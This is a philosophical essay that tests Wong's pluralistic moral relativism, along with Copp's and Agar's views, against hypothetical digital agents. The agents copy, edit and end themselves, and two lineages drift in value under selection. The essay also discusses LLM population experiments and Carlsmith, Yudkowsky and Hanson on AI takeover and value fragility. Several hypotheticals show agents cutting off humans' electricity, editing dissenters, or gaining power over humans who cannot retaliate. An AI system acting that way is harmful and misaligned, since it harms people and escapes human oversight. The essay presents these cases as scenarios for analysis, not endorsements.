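The universalist could then count a group's priorities among its circumstances, and propose the principle "Follow the priorities of your group, within the universal constraints." But people do not treat their moral priorities as they treat traffic rules. An English driver who arrives in France changes sides without regret, because all that matters is that everyone keeps to the same side. Wong's mother still put family before happiness when she lived in Minnesota, because she thought family mattered more.

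The permissive version has a different problem. If both practices are permissible, the universalist has to say that the daughter is mistaken when she says her mother did wrong, and that a mother who thought it her duty to read the letters would be mistaken too. Wong can say that both speak truly, but he then has to explain how they disagree. He told Marshall that people from different traditions give moral words overlapping meanings, which can differ a good deal on some issues. Mother and daughter may therefore have more common ground for an argument than Ines and the people of 2400, but where their meanings differ, Wong has the same difficulty explaining disagreement as other contextualists.

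Gowans also notes that someone could draw a more sceptical conclusion than Wong does. If human nature leaves so much open, perhaps we should stop talking about moral truth and say only that some moralities serve people adequately. He thinks Wong says little about this challenge. A group might not notice much difference if all its norms were called adequate rather than true, so it is not obvious what Wong gains by insisting on truth.

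### Dissenters and people in several groups

If a group's norms determine what is true for its members, members who reject those norms seem to be wrong by definition. Gowans imagines a few Confucian families in the United States who think the individualistic society around them has the wrong priorities. Both sets of priorities satisfy the universal constraints, but because the families are members of American society, Wong's truth condition appears to imply that they are mistaken. Gowans objects that a society's need for cooperation may give the families a reason to go along with the majority but does not show that their values are wrong.

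He considers an amendment under which a group's norms count only if everyone had a chance to join the discussion and the majority decided. This would treat dissenters more fairly, but it would not reflect anyone's reasons for accepting those norms. For example, people who think children owe their parents a great deal do not think so because a majority voted for it.

Gowans says Wong would not call the families mistaken, because they also belong to the Confucian tradition and are right by its norms. But then Wong faces a version of Lyons's problem about people who belong to several groups, because he has not said which group's norms decide whether the families' statements are true. If each combination of groups had its own truth conditions, Wong's theory would come close to subjectivism, on which moral truth varies from one individual to the next. Gowans assumes Wong wants to avoid this. Wong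 had argued that groups must make many of the choices that the constraints leave open, because leaving them all to individuals would cause chaos.

Wong gives the group less weight in his later interview with Marshall, where he says that belonging to a group does not make a person subject to its generally accepted norms. Other people teach us morality and moral language, so people who grow up in the same tradition usually have much in common morally. But each person absorbs several influences and makes sense of them in their own way, so their moral concepts may differ from their neighbours'.

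This protects the Confucian families but makes moral truth more individual. Wong can still say that no one, alone or in a group, can make the valley's morality true. However, he can no longer rely on shared norms to prevent chaos, so he relies instead on accommodation, which he says all moralities need precisely because people's influences are so mixed. Whether accommodation is enough seems to depend on the issue, since neighbours can put up with each other's views about opening letters but cannot each follow their own view about who owns the reservoir.

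### The bodhisattva ideal

The reciprocity constraint assumes that self-interest is a permanent part of human nature. Gowans points out that Mahayana Buddhists deny this. They hold that everyone can become a bodhisattva, someone who seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings. They also hold that long practice in generosity, patience, meditation and other disciplines can overcome self-interest completely. In their view, meditation reveals that people are not really distinct selves, so the self-interest that psychologists observe reflects a limited understanding of what people are.

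Wong could reply that a morality has to work for people as they mostly are. Very few people become bodhisattvas, and a village that relied on pure altruism would have trouble getting necessary work done. Gowans himself notes that some Buddhist moralities include forms of reciprocity. But this reply makes the need for a norm of reciprocity depend on how many people have overcome self-interest. Members of a monastery who had all overcome it would go on helping one another without such a norm. Wong's constraint would then hold for most human societies but not for every possible one, and the same doubt arises about any beings, including digital ones, whose motives differ from ours.

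Gowans also asks who gets to say what human nature is. Wong allows that approaches other than naturalism may be legitimate, and he does not want to treat the empirical sciences as the only source of knowledge about human beings. But if meditation might also be a source, Buddhists can challenge a constraint that he derives from psychology and biology. Wong argues similarly against the philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose emphasis on acquisitive motives he regards as a bias of American culture rather than a fact about human nature. A Buddhist could say that Wong's view of self-interest is also too narrow.

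### Copp's society-centred theory

David Copp also starts from the idea that morality exists to help people live together, but he expects true moralities to be more alike than Wong does. In *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), he argued that a moral code is justified for a society if the society would be rational to choose it. He later simplified the test in *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, where he says a code is justified if having it as the shared code would serve the society's needs and non-moral values better than any alternative. An act is wrong, relative to that society, if the justified code forbids it. Copp compares wrongness to weight, since an object weighs less on Mars than on Earth.

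Wong asks whether a morality is adequate, whereas Copp asks which code is best. Neither philosopher uses scores, but to illustrate the difference, suppose we could rate from 0 to 100 how well each of three codes would serve two societies, and that 60 counts as adequate.

| Code | Farming society | Trading society |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-centred | 82 | 74 |
| Autonomy-centred | 76 | 85 |
| The valley's code | 30 | 25 |

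In Wong's theory, either of the first two codes could be true in either society, depending on which one people there accepted. In Copp's, only the relationship-centred code is justified for the farmers and only the autonomy-centred one for the traders, whichever code they accept. Copp gives the example of a society whose members firmly prohibit birth control, although a code that permitted it would serve their needs better. On his theory, the permissive code is justified for them even if they show no sign of accepting it.

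A second farming society with the same circumstances and non-moral values would have the same justified code as the first. Copp also thinks that all societies have the same basic needs, such as maintaining their population and their system of cooperation from one generation to the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he therefore expects every justified code to promote people's survival, self-respect and friendships, and such codes to be quite similar overall. This similarity follows only if needs count for much more than a society's other values. If a society's love of adventure or of quiet could outweigh small differences in how well its needs were met, justified codes might vary almost as much as Wong's true moralities do. Despite his relativism, Copp argues in *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?* (1997) that some things are wrong without qualification.

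Wong would probably object to the scores themselves. He denies that any single coherent morality best expresses everything human beings value, so someone who cares most about family and someone who cares most about freedom might score the codes differently. Copp tries to prevent this by assessing codes only by a society's needs and non-moral values. However, Wong (2018) argues in *Relativism and pluralism in moral epistemology* that different moralities can serve morality's functions "equally well", which is a stronger claim than saying they are all adequate. If he needs the stronger claim, even a small difference in how well two moralities work could count against one of them.

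Gampel, in *Morality in a Natural World*, a review of Copp's 2007 book of the same name, objects that a society might thrive because its members believe that outsiders deserve no moral consideration. It seems Copp would then have to say that the belief is true, unless it harms the society in some way. Copp does count peaceful relations with neighbours among a society's needs, but a society much stronger than its neighbours may do well enough without peace.

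Wong has a similar difficulty. A people might treat one another well, raise their children lovingly, tolerate dissent at home, and raid weaker coastal towns every summer. They tell no lies about the townspeople and say only that they want the grain. Accommodation includes peaceful coexistence with people who hold rival moralities, so the raids would violate it. But Wong derives accommodation from the need to cooperate with people who disagree, and the raiders have no need to cooperate with towns they can always defeat.

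## Would Wong's limits hold for digital descendants?

Wong derives the universal constraints partly from what morality is for and partly from what human beings are like. Digital descendants might need morality for much the same purposes but have a very different nature. Wong developed his theory for human societies, so applying it to agents that can be copied, edited or merged is an extension, and he might not accept every step.

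Other theories based on human nature have the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martha Nussbaum links the virtues to experiences that all human beings share, such as bodily appetite and the distribution of resources. Software agents would have resources to distribute but perhaps no bodily appetites, so they might need justice but not moderation.

### Reciprocity without selfishness

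Wong argues that people need a norm of reciprocity because self-interest strains cooperation. Agents designed to have no self-interest might seem not to need such a norm.

But unselfish agents can still have different goals. Suppose one agent cares only about curing malaria and another only about mapping the seabed, and neither minds what happens to itself. If the malaria agent lends half its computing time to the seabed agent every week and gets none back, less work gets done on malaria, so it has good reason to stop lending. If we extend Wong's argument to such agents, the need for reciprocity arises whenever contributing hinders something the contributor cares about. To remove that need, designers would have to give every agent the same goal, or make them all care about contributing for its own sake.

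Copying makes it less clear who should receive the return. An agent with fifty copies might care about its whole lineage (itself and all its copies) but very little about any one of them. Suppose one copy spends a week repairing another lineage's database, and in return that lineage runs a different copy from the first lineage for a week. If the copy that did the work counts this as its own gain, it has received a fair return. If not, it has received nothing for its work. It may put up with this for a while, but this is the kind of strain that Wong thinks reciprocity relieves.

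### Care without a childhood

Wong thinks a morality must protect families because children need steady care to acquire effective agency. A digital agent could start as a copy of an adult who already had effective agency, and would then need no parents. Wong's argument for protecting families would fail for a society of such agents.

But the agents would still need to keep their effective agency, and editing could threaten it. Suppose an agent wants to begin a ten-year project, but its employer can change its goals overnight without asking. The agent may have clear priorities every morning, but it can't count on having the same ones next year, so it has little reason to start. A morality for editable agents might therefore have to restrict editing for much the same reason that a human morality has to protect childhood. Wong doesn't say this, but it seems to follow if families matter to his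 argument because they produce effective agency.

### Disagreement and editing

Accommodation is easier to extend to digital agents because it depends on disagreement rather than on bodies or upbringing. Two copies of the same agent agree about nearly everything when they separate. If one then works in a hospital for a year and the other in an insurance company, they may come to disagree about a lot. As long as they have different goals and depend on each other, they need some way to cooperate without full agreement.

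Unlike human beings, they could also merge. The merged agent would have nobody to disagree with, but it might want both to pay every patient's claim and to refuse most of them. Morality would then have to produce what Wong calls internal motivational coherence, rather than cooperation between two agents. If a whole society merged into one mind, it would not need reciprocity or accommodation, but it might still struggle to decide what mattered most.

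Alternatively, a majority could edit dissenters until they agreed. Wong thinks morality secures cooperation through beliefs that people hold without coercion or deception. Editing an agent against its will is presumably coercion, even if the agent is grateful afterwards. But an agent's makers could instead give it the majority's views from the start. They would not be overriding any earlier will and need not tell it anything false, so it is unclear whether Wong's argument would protect such an agent.

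### Does the copy-ending society pass?

The descendants who end a copy when its task is done know that it is conscious and has not consented. They don't rely on a falsehood, so they don't violate Wong's requirement that a morality be justifiable to those it governs. The copy's lack of a childhood doesn't put them outside Wong's limits either, because the copy began with an adult's abilities.

It is harder to say whether the descendants meet the constraint of reciprocity. A copy that cares about its lineage may get a return, because the contract it drafts benefits that lineage. A copy that wants to go on living works for an afternoon and gets nothing it values. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 copies want to go on living, and each could ruin the contract it is drafting. The descendants would then have to bargain with these copies or force them to work. Wong could object to force, but the descendants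 could reply that the other 970 copies cooperate willingly, and that human societies also use some force against people who reject their rules.

Accommodation provides the strongest objection to ending copies, because nobody can stay on constructive terms with a copy they have ended. But Wong derives accommodation from the need to keep cooperating, and nobody needs the copy's cooperation once the contract is finished. So the constraints count against the practice mainly when copies want to live and can make trouble before they die.

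### Whose nature sets the limits?

In the interview with Marshall, Wong says that moral norms must suit "the nature of the human beings they govern", and later he speaks of "the nature of the beings it governs". He is discussing human beings both times, but the two phrases suggest different ways of extending his theory. Human nature could set the limits for every morality, whoever holds it (the fixed reading), or the limits could depend on the nature of the beings that a morality governs (the variable reading).

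| Digital morality | Fixed reading | Variable reading |
|---|---|---|
| No norm of reciprocity, among agents who all have the same goal | Fails | Passes |
| No relationships like those in a family, among agents who begin as adults | Fails | Passes |
| Workers have low status because of a lie about their abilities | Fails | Fails |
| Workers get nothing back because their designers made them want nothing | Fails | Passes |

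The fixed reading gives strange verdicts in the first two rows. The moralities there may suit their holders perfectly, and they fail only because human beings could not live by them. In Wong's comparison with bridges, this is like condemning a steel bridge because a stone one of the same design would have collapsed. Limiting Wong's theory to human moralities would avoid these verdicts, but then the theory could not be used to judge digital ones.

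The variable reading fits the comparison better, since engineers with stronger materials can build longer spans. But the materials of a morality are the beings who live by it, so a designer whose morality doesn't suit those beings can change the beings instead of the morality. In the valley described earlier, the reservoir owners falsely believe that their workers cannot plan ahead. The owners could replace these workers with digital ones who form no attachments, never object, have no goals that their work sets back and really cannot plan ahead. The owners' belief would then be true, and there would be no neglected children or exiled dissenters. On the variable reading, the valley's morality would satisfy Wong's limits without any change in its customs.

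Wong's best defence is that morality must promote individual flourishing, which requires effective agency, and workers who cannot plan lack effective agency. His narrower description of morality's function, as ordering a person's motives, would not help, because the new workers' motives are in perfect order. Even on the broader description, the owners may say that flourishing differs from one kind of being to another, and that their workers can do well without planning, as a dog can. To answer them, Wong would need an account of flourishing that designers could not satisfy simply by building beings who need less.

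### Agar's species-relativism

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that may have no value for members of another. According to Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021), Agar calls this position species-relativism. His book *Humanity's End* (2010) opposes radical enhancement, which he defines in *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010) as raising human abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans.

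Agar does not accept cultural relativism. He thinks that people who reject it on the grounds that biology shapes morality should be open to the idea that species with different biologies have different moralities. He also thinks that the wrongness of murder or theft must have something to do with how competent human judges react to such acts. So if we changed those reactions by becoming posthuman, we could change what is morally true.

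Agar concludes that human beings should judge enhancement by human standards. This resembles appraiser relativism with the species as the relevant group. He needs to show only that posthuman life would lack things that human beings rightly value, whereas Wong needs to show that a posthuman morality would be inadequate. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, agrees that posthumans might not enjoy what we enjoy, just as few of us take much pleasure in picking lice out of each other's hair, as our chimpanzee relatives do.

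Blackford agrees with Agar that no values are objectively authoritative, but doubts that human beings share enough values to settle the question. People generally care about their society's security, love their families and have some empathy for strangers. Beyond this, their values vary a great deal, and many may want to escape human limits such as ageing. Someone who judges radical enhancement by human standards might therefore welcome it. Blackford suggests that Agar would do better to appeal to values he shares with his readers.

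The philosopher Mark Walker asked Agar about a pill that would stop a child's development at the age of ten. If people should protect the values they have now, it seems a child should take the pill, since growing up usually means losing interest in things like model aeroplanes. Agar replies that children know childhood is temporary, whereas adults do not see adulthood as a stage on the way to something else. But adults who had grown up expecting enhancement might see adulthood as such a stage.

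Another problem is that Agar uses the common biological definition of a species, a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Blackford points out that Agar's main objections don't depend on this definition. For example, Agar worries that people with extremely long lives would become more afraid of death and less attached to those they love, which could happen even if they were still able to have children with everyone else.

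Digital agents do not breed, so this definition does not fit them. Bronstein suggests that Agar could instead define a species as a group engaged in "a common act of social reproduction", which we can take to mean bringing up new members and passing on a way of life. Humans and digital agents who did this together could belong to one species, while digital agents who had cut themselves off would belong to another. But two human societies that had never met might also count as separate species, which would bring Agar's view close to the cultural relativism he rejects.

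### Outsiders who can return nothing

Agar also fears what posthumans might do to us. Bronstein compares the gap in ability between posthumans and humans to the one between humans and chimpanzees, which could make moral reciprocity impossible. Agar expects that if posthumans treated morality as a bargain, they would give humans fewer rights as human contributions mattered less.

Suppose ten million digital agents form a society that meets Wong's constraints among its own members. They repay favours, restrict editing, tolerate dissent and don't lie. They also own the power stations that supply the nearby towns. The people there cannot pay for electricity and have nothing else the agents want, so the agents cut off their power in January, and the people are too weak to retaliate.

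The constraint of reciprocity might help the townspeople, because human beings built the first agents. Adults who care for their ageing parents also repay people who may have nothing more to give, but they expect to grow old too, so they benefit from keeping the custom going. Digital agents need not grow old, but they may become obsolete, and an agent that watches its makers freeze could wonder what will happen to it when a faster model arrives. The society could reassure it by promising to look after obsolete agents but not human beings. People already make a similar distinction when farmers send dairy cows to slaughter for giving less milk, which doesn't make people worry about their own support in old age.

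Wong's rule against justifying subordination by falsehoods does not help much either. The agents say only that humans are slower and cannot pay, and both claims are true. The rule forbids lying about people's abilities, but it allows the agents to conclude that less able beings matter less. As for accommodation, the agents have no more need to cooperate with the towns than the raiders had with the coastal towns. Blackford warns that cooperation could break down if humans and posthumans had no empathy for each other, but that would trouble the agents only if they still needed us.

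Wong recognises that power affects whom people include. He told Marshall that we have an incentive to regard others as normal and intelligible if they have resources or skills we need. In the nineteenth century, a Chinese official who was trying to stop the opium trade studied a Western textbook on international law to justify himself to the Western nations. Britain went to war to impose the trade anyway. Wong thinks the concept of rights entered Chinese thought because the Western nations had become so powerful that China had to address them in their own terms. The townspeople have no such power. They might sign a treaty giving up their claim to electricity in return for blankets, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that an agreement made under great inequality may be prudent for the weaker side without having real moral authority.

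Compassion does not depend on what someone can offer in return. Wong retells a story in which the Confucian philosopher Mencius reminds King Xuan that he once spared an ox on its way to slaughter because he could not bear its trembling. The king had a sheep killed instead, but he had not seen the sheep's fear. The ox could do nothing for the king, and Mencius wants him to feel the same compassion for his people. Mencius thought compassion was natural but needed cultivation. Wong does not make it a universal constraint, though one could try to extend his theory by arguing that people cannot easily live by a morality that requires them to ignore suffering in front of them. That argument would apply to digital agents only if their designers had made them compassionate.

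Some philosophers look for protection that does not depend on what the stronger side needs or feels. According to Bronstein, James Hughes hopes that humans, chimpanzees and posthumans will have common rights because they are all persons. Agar finds it unclear how posthumans would come to accept this, when humans still do not accept it for great apes. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Philippa Foot thought the concept of morality limits what can count as a moral code. If this limit rules out codes that ignore helpless outsiders, it rules out the agents' code, whatever the agents' nature. But Wong could not simply add this limit, because it does not come from morality's functions and might also disqualify many human moralities that give almost nothing to animals.

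Without such a limit, the townspeople can still truly say, by their own norms, that the agents are wronging them. But on the variable reading of Wong's theory, they cannot say that the agents' morality is false.

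## When is value drift among digital agents a loss?

Imagine a population of digital agents that consists of two lineages. Agents in lineage A will not end a copy without its consent, so some of their computers are always running copies that have finished their work. Agents in lineage B end a copy as soon as its task is done and use the computer to run another. At the start A makes up 99% of the population and B makes up 1%, but B's numbers grow 10% faster in each generation. After n generations, the ratio of B to A is

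(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

and it first exceeds 1 when n is 49.

| Generation | B's share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 24 | 9.0% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 49 | 51.9% |
| 97 | 99.1% |

The population changes slowly at first, and halfway to the crossover nine in ten agents still belong to lineage A. By generation 97 the two lineages have swapped their starting shares of the population, though no agent has changed its mind about anything.

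According to appraiser relativism, an agent in A who calls this a loss speaks truly, and so does an agent in B who calls it a gain. But A's verdict depends on exactly what A's agents value. Suppose A stays at 990 agents while B grows from 10 to 1,067. If A's agents value only the existence of agents like themselves, they have lost nothing. If they want as few minds as possible to be ended against their will, things get worse by their standard in every generation, even though A hasn't shrunk.

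An agent relativist cannot find a loss here, because each lineage acts rightly by its own standard and the takeover is not anyone's act. An act that led to the takeover might still be wrong. If A sold B the computers B grew on, and A's standard forbids helping others to end copies, then A acted wrongly. But if B had built the same computers itself, no act would have been wrong, and just as many copies would have ended.

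On Wong's theory, the population has become less moral only if B's morality breaks the universal constraints. If it doesn't, one true morality has replaced another, and A's agents can regret the change only by their own local criteria. Whether B's morality breaks the constraints depends partly on whether the copies want to go on living and can make trouble. The verdict would be clearer if B kept its copies working by falsely telling them that their memories would pass to the original. B would then be justifying their low position with a lie, which the constraints forbid, so its growth would be a loss whatever anyone's priorities were.

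### Changes that the earlier agents would endorse

Now take A alone. Its rule forbids ending a copy but allows an agent to pause one and never restart it. An agent argues that a copy paused forever loses everything an ended copy loses. The others look for a mistake in the argument, find none, and start waking their paused copies.

Every agent in A has changed its values within a week, but this is a gain by their earlier reflective standard, because they would have endorsed the change beforehand if they had heard the argument. In the case of the two lineages, no agent changed its values, but the result is a loss by the original majority's standard.

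Many real cases would be harder to classify. As B gains on them, A's agents might come across an argument that consent doesn't matter for copies that live less than an hour. The argument may be good, or they may find it convincing because it would let them compete. One test would be whether they would have accepted it in generation 0, when they had nothing to gain by doing so. Selection can also work against reflection. If A's agents spend a tenth of their time on moral arguments and B's agents spend none, B may grow faster for that reason alone, and the population will gradually lose the habit of checking its values.

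### Experiments with populations of AI agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a small-scale takeover of this kind. The researchers gave 20 agents, all run on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one used by the five most profitable agents.

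Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that charged agents for mistakes, and fell from 37% to 10% in the one that charged them for tokens. Agents in the second market at first wrote an average of 309 tokens per problem, and an agent that kept this up would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. Accuracy fell because agents that skipped the working lasted longer but got the sums wrong. Late prompts included instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In 8 of the 10 runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

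The agents could not have learned any of this, because Pilgrim and colleagues never told them how the payments worked, gave them no feedback and left them without any memory of earlier rounds. In a third condition, the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents each round, regardless of performance. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewording may itself favour careful prompts. Some of the rise to 94% could therefore be due to rewording rather than selection, whereas the fall to 10% went against any such tendency.

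The experiment used only one model, and it measured accuracy and wordiness, which are not values. Still, accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nobody had put a price on it, because it was tied to something that did have a price. Whatever makes B grow faster could likewise bring along other traits that neither lineage has thought about. Anyone who wanted correct answers would call the collapse a loss. An agent relativist might be able to agree, since a calculator that gets nine sums in ten wrong is presumably failing by the standard in its own prompt.

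Cooperation is closer to a moral norm. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a donation game for ten generations, and the top half of each generation survived to advise the next. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. But Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the advice and the new strategies were biased in one direction from the start, regardless of which agents survived.

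Values can also spread by persuasion. *ValueFlow* (2026) uses the model Qwen3-8B to estimate how susceptible an agent is to shifts in 56 values. Values concerned with the good of others were the most resistant as a group, while an agent's concern for its public image shifted much more easily. Social power was also among the resistant values, so a value's stability is not evidence that it is good. Values that resist persuasion can still be lost if the lineages that hold them die out.

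Before deciding that a population has lost its values, one also has to know that it had them. In the simulated societies of *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, about 1,200 personas, each assigned a value profile from survey data, argued about topics such as water limits for farmers. The share of personas with moderate positions on both of the survey's scales fell from 19.8% as assigned to 13.0% with GPT-4o and 6.6% with Gemma-4-E4B. Most of the distortion was there at the outset, before other personas could have talked the moderates out of their positions. More than half of all the personas did not clearly express their assigned values even in their first two conversations, as judged by another language model, and few moved much after that.

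### Who "we" are when agents fork

So far every agent has belonged to exactly one lineage. But someone could copy an agent from A and edit the copy so that it no longer cares about consent. The copy would belong to A by descent but to B by its values. Pilgrim and colleagues traced lineages by descent. They reworded the prompt at every step, so the descendants of one founder could end up with quite different instructions.

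For an agent relativist, whether the edited agent does wrong when it ends a copy depends on whether descent or values determine its group. If descent does, the agent must answer to a standard it has never held. If values do, anyone who wants to end copies without wrongdoing can edit an agent first and let it end them.

Treating the whole population as one group with the majority's standard would be no better. Ending copies would then be wrong in generation 48, when B has 49.5% of the population, and right in generation 49, when it has 51.9%, even though nothing about the copies would have changed.

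If a generation lasts a week, all this takes less than a year. If an agent in A wrote in January that "our society protects its copies", this would describe only a minority of the society by December. An appraiser relativist who wants drift to count as a loss has to fix "our values" to a particular time, and in this case specifying only the year would not be precise enough.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson doubts that the speed of such a change matters, because he isn't sure why he should care about clock time instead of the rate at which creatures experience events. If these agents think a thousand times faster than human beings, then 49 weeks contain about 940 years of experience for them, and to them B's rise is no quicker than the change from medieval values to modern ones. But finding a reflective standard takes time. If a human being needed a year to work out whether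 B's practice was acceptable, B would already be in the majority by then.

The line between "us" and "them" need not run between humans and machines either. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay about Hanson points out that clever people could in principle band together against everyone else, but don't, because cleverness gives them no shared cause. Similarly, a human who cares what happens to copies might have more in common with lineage A than with a neighbour who sides with B.

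### Would human descendants be any different?

Hanson thinks people who fear the values of AIs are really afraid of change between generations. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he argued that their concerns depend little on how artificial or intelligent our descendants will be. Humanity's power has grown faster after each great transition, from primates to humans to farmers to industry, and faster change means more conflict between one generation and the next.

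Hanson (2024) writes in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* that rapid changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason". In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz reports a conversation in which Hanson explains modern values by wealth. Hard conditions once gave people farmers' values, and as those conditions eased, people partly returned to foragers' values. They still put up with hierarchy and obedience at work, but at home they like democracy, travel and art. This account explains the change without requiring anyone to have refuted the old values.

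Hanson thinks a special fear of AI descendants looks like partiality, or "othering", if human values would have drifted far from ours anyway. He also gives reasons to expect AIs to differ from us less than people fear. In his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he argues that companies will design AIs to fit into roles made for humans, and that companies and their customers will test the AIs because most mistakes would hurt them. He also thinks that law and the threat of punishment keep the peace among people today much more than kindness does, and could do so among AIs. *AIs will be our mind children* (2023), a later essay in the same magazine, argues that most of what humans hand down is now culture, so AIs that inherit our laughter, friendship, law and liberty are our descendants too.

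Carlsmith finds this second set of reasons too quick. An AI trained to do well in a human economy need not have values much like ours, and laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs hold most of the power. A reader of the 2012 comment on LessWrong objects that human generations have disagreed about matters such as which god to worship, a small difference compared with wanting to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing material. Hanson answered in 2025 that culture makes human desires very pliable too. He also holds that a mind's training reveals something about what it will want later. The size of the difference in values is an empirical question, and it matters more than whether our descendants are made of silicon.

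An appraiser relativist may wonder what is wrong with partiality. Some people's standards give extra weight to their own species or their own grandchildren, and pointing this out cannot show that they are mistaken. Hanson's charge of partiality is more damaging to people who say that only values matter. If such a person would not mind B's practice among her great-grandchildren but is horrified by it among AIs, she is inconsistent by her own standard. She could become consistent by fearing the AIs less, as Hanson would like, or by worrying more about her great-grandchildren.

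### The Greek test

Carlsmith draws the second conclusion. Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not make our values more Greek, but almost any population would pass that test. Carlsmith would instead ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they did not.

This creates a dilemma for Hanson. If Aristotle would welcome the end of slavery once somebody explained what was wrong with it, then history is encouraging, but it isn't an example of values changing without reason. If the Greeks would be horrified by us however long they thought about it, history does illustrate Hanson's point, but the lesson he wants to draw is puzzling, because people who followed the Greeks' example could expect to be horrified by their own descendants, even on reflection. Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

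Unlike Aristotle, digital agents can be stored and asked the question later. A's agents could store a hundred of their number in generation 0, wake them in generation 49, and give them time to look around, hear B's arguments and think. If ninety of them still objected to ending copies, that would be good evidence that the change was a loss by A's reflective standard. It wouldn't be conclusive, because whoever chose what the hundred saw and heard could influence their judgment, and a long stay among B's agents might change their values in ways that had nothing to do with reasons.

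The test also measures the change only by the earlier agents' standard. A hundred stored agents from B would be delighted when woken. Someone who uses the Greek test has already assumed a form of appraiser relativism in which the earlier generation is the judge and the standard is what it would think on reflection. B's agents could accept every result of the test and still see no reason for regret.

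### How far does the distrust go?

Carlsmith worries in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that some familiar arguments about AI imply that people who judge the future by their own standard can accept almost no difference from that standard.

The arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who holds that human value is fragile. For instance, a future that kept everything people care about except their dislike of boredom might consist of one perfect experience replayed forever. Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows. Two standards can agree about all the familiar cases and still disagree about most possible worlds. The disagreement does little harm when an agent has modest power, because it chooses among familiar options. But an agent with enormous power searches all possible worlds for the one that is best by its own standard, and that world may be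 no better by the other standard than one picked at random.

If you have 12 units of resources to divide among pleasure, freedom and variety, and you score a world by multiplying the three amounts, the best you can do is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Your neighbour cares about pleasure and freedom but not variety. If she can move one unit out of variety and split it between the other two, the world scores 4.5 × 4.5 × 3 = 60.75 by your standard, about 5% less. If she controls all 12 units, she chooses 6, 6 and 0, and the world scores 0 by your standard.

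The result depends heavily on multiplying the three amounts. If you added them instead, her world and yours would both score 12, and you would have no reason to mind. Small differences in values are disastrous only if somebody has the power to remove something you value completely and nothing else can make up for its loss. Yudkowsky assumes both conditions hold, and Carlsmith considers both open to question.

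Yudkowsky directs the argument at AIs, but Carlsmith notices that nothing in it is specific to them. Some of his friends would be happy with a universe of endless bliss, or with good experiences that had no contact with reality, so by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures may be worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and with unlimited power they would fill the universe with bliss. Negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering and would empty it, though the two groups think in similar ways and read the same blogs. Even classical utilitarians might disagree among themselves over the exact definition of pleasure. By this reasoning, the only safe ruler of the universe is you as you are now, because after reading a book or falling in love you may never have quite the same values again.

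An objectivist can stop before this point. If there is a moral truth, careful reflection might bring everyone closer to it and so closer to each other. Yudkowsky himself remarks that reality corrects wrong predictions but not ultimate goals. An appraiser relativist presumably has to agree, and can then expect people to converge only if human psychology happens to lead them the same way. Carlsmith thinks it may, but points out that nobody has yet defended this claim and that it would be very convenient if true.

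Carlsmith does not accept the bleak conclusion, and he says it is not Yudkowsky's view either. He thinks plenty of people, even with total power, would make a future far better than one full of paperclips. In his view, most of the trouble comes from imagining a single agent with total power. People already live beside neighbours whose ideal universe they would hate, but laws, rivals and shared norms stop those neighbours from creating it. On this view, A should worry about B's share of power at least as much as about B's values. A can still protect copies and bargain for more in generation 24, when B has 9% of the population, but not in generation 97.

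A balance of power is not enough, however. Carlsmith imagines a world divided among AIs that each want to maximize the supply of some office product, such as staples or thumbtacks. No AI dominates this world, but almost nothing in it is worth having. Someone also needs at least enough power to protect what people care about.

One reader of the essay thinks the argument must have gone wrong earlier. If you are worse off whenever the world gains powerful beings who don't share your values, then every birth is bad for you, because the child won't share your values exactly and will reduce your share of power. Yet few people think they would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than one of 8 billion. This objection to the general argument is fair, but it has less force in the case of the two lineages, because children do not usually grow up to form a single bloc that agrees about everything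 and grows 10% faster than everyone else.

### Is adaptive change good change?

Since 2024 Hanson has been increasingly alarmed by what he calls cultural drift. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a reader's summary of a talk he gave that year, competition between cultures used to matter more than change within them. Over the last couple of hundred years, many cultures have merged into a few, and war and famine have become rarer, so selection between cultures has weakened. Norms within cultures keep changing, but selection removes fewer of the ones that work badly. Hanson wrote in October 2026 that unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation", civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely.

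B's rise is value drift in the broad sense, but Hanson would not call it cultural drift, because selection drove every step of it. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he even hopes for something similar. He suggests that capitalism could select among AI cultures strongly enough to end cultural drift, as long as people don't shield AIs from competition out of love or force them to copy human culture out of fear.

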